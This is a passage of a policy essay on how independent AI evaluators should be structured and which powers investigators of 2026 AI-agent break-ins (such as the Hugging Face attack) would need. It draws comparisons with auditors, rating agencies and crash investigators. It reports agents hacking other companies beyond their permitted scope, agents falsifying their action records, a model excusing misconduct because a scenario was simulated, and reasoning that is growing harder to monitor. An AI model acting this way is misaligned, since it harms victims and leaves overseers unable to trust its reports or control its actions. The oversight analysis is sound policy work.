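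That last rule would have required the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic to leave the team. The ban on other services would be a serious problem for Accenture, and possibly for Apollo if developers bought its monitoring tools, but METR could easily comply.

Gyges thinks METR's personal ties would probably force it to withdraw under auditing rules. Having friends at a client doesn't automatically disqualify an auditor, but close friendships can. In 2016, the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two US cases, one about an auditor's romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer and the other about a partner's close friendship with a client's finance chief. METR's phrase "strong social ties" could describe relationships that would disqualify an auditor or ones that wouldn't.

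Some of these rules would work badly in AI evaluation. A large accounting firm has many partners who can take over an audit after five years. METR has 25 named technical staff, and few people anywhere have experience of defeating a frontier developer's monitors. Mandatory rotation might replace an expert with someone who can't find the same problems. Long bans on former employees would cause a similar loss of expertise, so it seems better to require evaluators to disclose past jobs and to set stricter rules for shares they currently hold and jobs they are discussing.

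Financial auditors can check a company's figures against accounting standards. Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute.

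Without standards like those in accounting, independence matters more. When an auditor approves false accounts, another accountant can often show which rule the company broke. But an evaluator who wrongly judges a risk to be low can attribute the mistake to honest uncertainty, and outsiders may never know whether a friendship influenced the judgement. Repeatable tests would help because another team could check the results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that such tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

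### What happened when issuers paid for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, which gave the agencies a reason to please those companies.

Moody's switched from charging investors for bond ratings to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974, which let researchers compare the two systems. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), studied bonds that both agencies had rated. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers too. This is decent evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, even with no sign that any analyst had acted dishonestly.

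The consequences were much worse in the 2000s, when banks could take a mortgage security to another rating agency if they expected a low rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis. The way agencies were paid was one cause, and their poor models of the housing market also contributed.

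This record is most relevant to Irregular, Apollo and Accenture, because they charge the companies whose models they assess. METR doesn't charge, but a developer could still prefer METR to an evaluator it expected to be harsher. Developers have less reason than bond issuers did to shop for a lenient assessment. Issuers needed a good rating because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, while developers can generally release a model without an outside evaluator's approval. That would change if governments made release depend on a favourable assessment.

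Changing who pays evaluators can make them more independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. These changes made false reports of compliance much rarer, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone.

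Frontier developers could pay into a similar pool, which would fit Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding. Random assignment would be harder, because only one or two organisations may be able to do a given assessment. The pool's managers could still choose between them, and could pay a second team to recheck part of the work. They could also buy computing credits, so that METR no longer depended on gifts from the companies it assesses.

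AI developers could adopt another auditing rule without needing more experts. When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, it must announce this within four business days and describe any important recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Under the same rule, Anthropic could still end METR's access after a harsh review, but it would have to announce the decision.

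## What powers would an incident investigator need?

Every outside investigation of the 2026 break-ins has needed the consent of the company whose model did the hacking. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The paper covers the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings.

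According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, METR wants independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them closely.

### Five questions and what each requires

METR's questions fall under five headings. The last two columns include records, such as network logs, that the 2026 incidents showed to be useful.

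| Question | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Transcripts, network logs, the safeguards in force | Complete records, the test environment, staff interviews |
| Why did the model do it? | How its reasoning changed, and how it acts when the evidence changes | The ability to run every model involved |
| Is it part of a pattern? | Similar behaviour in other tests and in internal use | The developer's incident log and unrelated transcripts |
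| Could it have been worse? | Behaviour in similar situations with more at stake | The models, without their safeguards, in a sealed environment |
| How did training produce it? | Training episodes that rewarded the behaviour | Training data, checkpoints and computing power |

The answer to the first question depends on who selects the records. The Hugging Face investigators could conclude little until OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Victims' records are a useful check because the developer doesn't choose them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, in its own analysis, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could compare those actions with the transcripts to see whether any were missing. Because some agents falsified their records, the investigator could also check whether any actions were misdescribed.

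An investigator can know what a model did without knowing why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone can't prove misalignment, and reports that researchers who followed up worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. In the Claude incidents, however, Anthropic at first accepted a fairly innocent explanation, then gave it up after replaying the attacks with altered evidence. An investigator who had only the transcripts and couldn't run such replays could easily have stopped at the first explanation.

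Investigators need to see more than one incident to look for a pattern. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. A developer's incident log would help, but it contains only what somebody noticed, so investigators would also need to search ordinary transcripts.

To find out whether a model would have done something worse, investigators have to test it in a situation where it could. For example, they could replay the Hugging Face attack against a simulated hospital and count how many agents still took part. The result would be hard to interpret if the agents detected that the hospital was fake.

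For the question about training, METR wants investigators to run AI classifiers over the training data and count how often similar behaviour occurred. They would need the whole set. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had used the artificiality of a simulation to excuse bad behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In a random sample of 1,000 episodes, the chance of finding no example at all would be:

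$$(1 - 0.00025)^{1000} \approx 0.78$$

Ten million episodes would contain about 2,500 examples. But a complete count wouldn't prove that those examples caused the incident. Stronger evidence would come from an ablation, in which researchers retrain the model without part of the data and see whether its behaviour changes. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be extremely expensive. Investigators could start from a saved checkpoint instead, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but they would still need the developer's machines and probably its engineers.

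METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. American air-crash investigators already work in two stages, usually publishing a preliminary report after about a month and a final one after a year or two.

### How crash investigators get their evidence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and some accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly so that it could criticise the department that regulates the airlines.

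An airline must notify the Board of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, recordings and records. Investigators can then enter the site, test the parts and copy documents. The Board can also subpoena papers and witnesses and question people under oath. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Board can ask a federal court to enforce it.

The Board doesn't employ experts on every aircraft, so under its party system it invites organisations that can supply technical knowledge, typically the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. Their experts work under NTSB staff, help gather the facts and may propose findings, but the Board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. Companies can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

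OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face investigation was a little like that of a party to an investigation, since its staff explained the systems and gathered data. But OpenAI also agreed on the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. Anthropic had even more control over METR's October review, which it could have vetoed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes.

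The NTSB can also discipline a party. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters non-public details about a panel that had blown off one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft in flight. The Board stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing and barred it from questioning other participants at the coming hearing. The Board could do this without losing access to Boeing's records because it could still subpoena them. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating with METR in August, METR would have had no other way to get the transcripts.

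The RAND Corporation's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned that under the party system, companies facing large lawsuits have a reason to steer the investigations they are helping with. The law that keeps the Board's conclusions out of damages suits reduces this incentive somewhat, though victims can still use the investigators' factual reports.

Copying that rule might not reassure OpenAI much. LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the attack, wants an injunction instead of damages, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, and California wants penalties as well as an injunction. To encourage developers to talk, a rule for AI would have to cover such cases too. But a rule that broad could deprive a state of its best evidence that a developer had been careless. Keeping only the investigator's analysis out of court seems a reasonable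 compromise, since a state could still use the facts.

The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes but can't order them. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, and give reasons for any refusal. Companies have no equivalent legal duty, though many reply. An AI investigator would need developers themselves to respond, because no American regulator has authority over frontier models comparable to the department's authority over transportation.

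All this costs roughly $140 million a year, and taxpayers provide most of it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and that money has to pay for its capability research and risk assessments as well as incident investigations. A public AI investigator would not have to be huge, but it would have to compete with AI developers for staff.

### Where the comparison fails

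An investigator can put an AI model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail to see whether it acts differently. Crash investigators can't do this with pilots, so motive is much easier to investigate in AI incidents than in aviation. Because these reruns require the model, it is the most important evidence, but the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

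An investigator therefore most urgently needs the power to order a developer to preserve the model, its checkpoints, the transcripts and the test environment from the moment the developer discovers an incident. The investigator can issue a subpoena weeks later, but it won't recover a deleted checkpoint. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company. An encrypted copy that the developer and the investigator could open only together would preserve the evidence without leaving the model in use.

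A preserved model may still not be enough to reproduce an incident. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent's actions depended on what others had posted on their message board. Rerunning a single agent from a saved transcript takes fairly little computing power, but repeating the whole episode would take a great deal and would also require an imitation of every outside system the agents touched.

Commercial secrecy is a more familiar problem. Aircraft makers also have secrets, which the law lets the NTSB disclose when safety requires it. But a model's weights are more sensitive than drawings of a jet engine, because a thief can run the model but would still have to build the engine. Investigators should probably work on the developer's own machines, because an organisation that held several companies' models would be an obvious target. After the theft of METR's key in March, attackers also probed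 its public systems, though METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Crashes are also hard to hide, whereas nobody noticed Claude's January break-in for about seven months. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many AI incidents occur because companies may never report them. OpenAI has partly conceded this, writing in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, and promising a framework. California's reporting law would not have alerted an investigator to any of the break-ins from Irregular's environment.

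Unlike the measurements in a flight recorder, a model's chain of thought may become less readable as models change. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026), who runs Apollo Research, warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. Asked at the hearing how far away models were from communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English. If investigators can learn less from reading a model's reasoning, they will have a greater need to run the model and examine its activations.

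An investigator would also need powers that work across borders. An American subpoena might not easily reach network logs that Irregular keeps in Israel. Under an international aviation agreement, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send representatives. AI has no such agreement, and it isn't obvious which country should lead when an American model attacks a company elsewhere during a test run by an Israeli firm.

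### What Congress has considered

A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held the hearing on 30 September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, so Congress already has a power that METR lacks.

METR's president told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and better monitoring during training, testing and use.

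The senators talked more about liability. Hawley wants developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim need not prove carelessness.

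Liability would make developers pay for the harm, and a lawsuit lets the victim's lawyers demand documents. But Ohm's version wouldn't cover the known break-ins from Irregular's environment, which apparently hurt nobody and damaged no critical infrastructure. Lawyers also look for evidence that helps their client, and may settle before anyone establishes why the model attacked. These ideas would need legislation to take effect.

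Several senators objected that stricter rules could help China. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run free. Liu reports this as an argument about slowing development. It has much less force against investigations, because preserving one model and its transcripts after an attack need not delay training the next.

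Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow dangerous models and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. According to a news story on the website of Lieu's office, the department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

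The department would need public money to pay experts who could make that judgement. Its main difficulty would be acting in time. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack with its own models a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, so officials who relied on OpenAI's report would have given their order too late. An order to shut a model down should also require that the model be preserved, or the government could lose the evidence it needs to explain the attack.

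### A request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, a UK parliamentary committee asked for METR's unredacted report, presumably the November study from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Such a request is easy to make and needs no new law. House of Commons committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but they can do little to enforce this against people outside the country.

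Parliamentary committees have occasionally found a way to obtain a foreign company's documents. In 2018, a Commons committee investigating Facebook learned that the founder of an American software company, which was suing Facebook, was visiting London. He had internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The committee sent an official to his hotel, obtained the documents under threat of punishment, and published many of them. Mark Zuckerberg stayed away from London and never testified to the committee.

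Anthropic has an office in London, but METR and the full report are in the United States, so the committee will probably depend on both organisations cooperating voluntarily. Anthropic's best argument for refusing is that Parliament could publish what it receives, including details that might help competitors. The committee could offer to read the report in private. Its members would then know whether the redactions hid anything alarming, but they would be relying on METR's account of the evidence because they could not examine Anthropic's data themselves.

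### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Other proposals would set up outside scrutiny before anything goes wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with secure access to non-public information check developers' safety claims and practices. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest resembles a good version of today's outside assessments, which cover particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

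The grades would show readers how much an evaluator could see, which they now have to work out from footnotes. They would also discourage developers from presenting a two-week review as a full audit. The scheme is a proposal without legal force, and its upper levels depend partly on methods that researchers still have to develop. Developers would probably pay, perhaps because insurers, investors or large customers demanded an audit.

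A contract can give an auditor only the powers the developer accepts, which is its main weakness in an emergency. Still, a contract signed in advance could require the developer to preserve evidence after any break-in and admit the auditor within a day. A developer would find it easier to agree to these terms before an attack than in the week after one.

Another approach is for governments to license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcomes it wants, and the licensed regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. Developers must choose and pay a regulator, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if it does a poor job.

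California considered a voluntary version in 2025, Senate Bill 813, but the bill stalled that year. It would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Such a body could demand incident records as a condition of certification, which would give it real power over developers that value the legal protection.

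The strongest objection is that verifiers would compete for developers' fees, much as credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business. The legal protection makes this worse, because it gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient verifier and leaves victims with a weaker claim if that verifier was wrong. A government could assign verifiers to developers, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to make the system inventive.

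### The EU's powers

The European Union has gone furthest, with a code of practice under its AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures.

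To find out whether an incident could have been worse, an investigator would need access to a model that doesn't simply refuse requests. Developers bear the cost of access, and the code limits retaliation against evaluators who follow its rules. But the code also makes an exception for developers who can't find an evaluator, which could matter because so few organisations do this work. A developer might set terms so demanding that no evaluator applies, and still comply with the code.

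The Act itself gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers. The Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if those prove insufficient or if an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and public money pays for its staff.

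On paper, the AI Office could therefore appoint METR to examine a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol and require OpenAI to cooperate. It would find it harder to investigate the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market.
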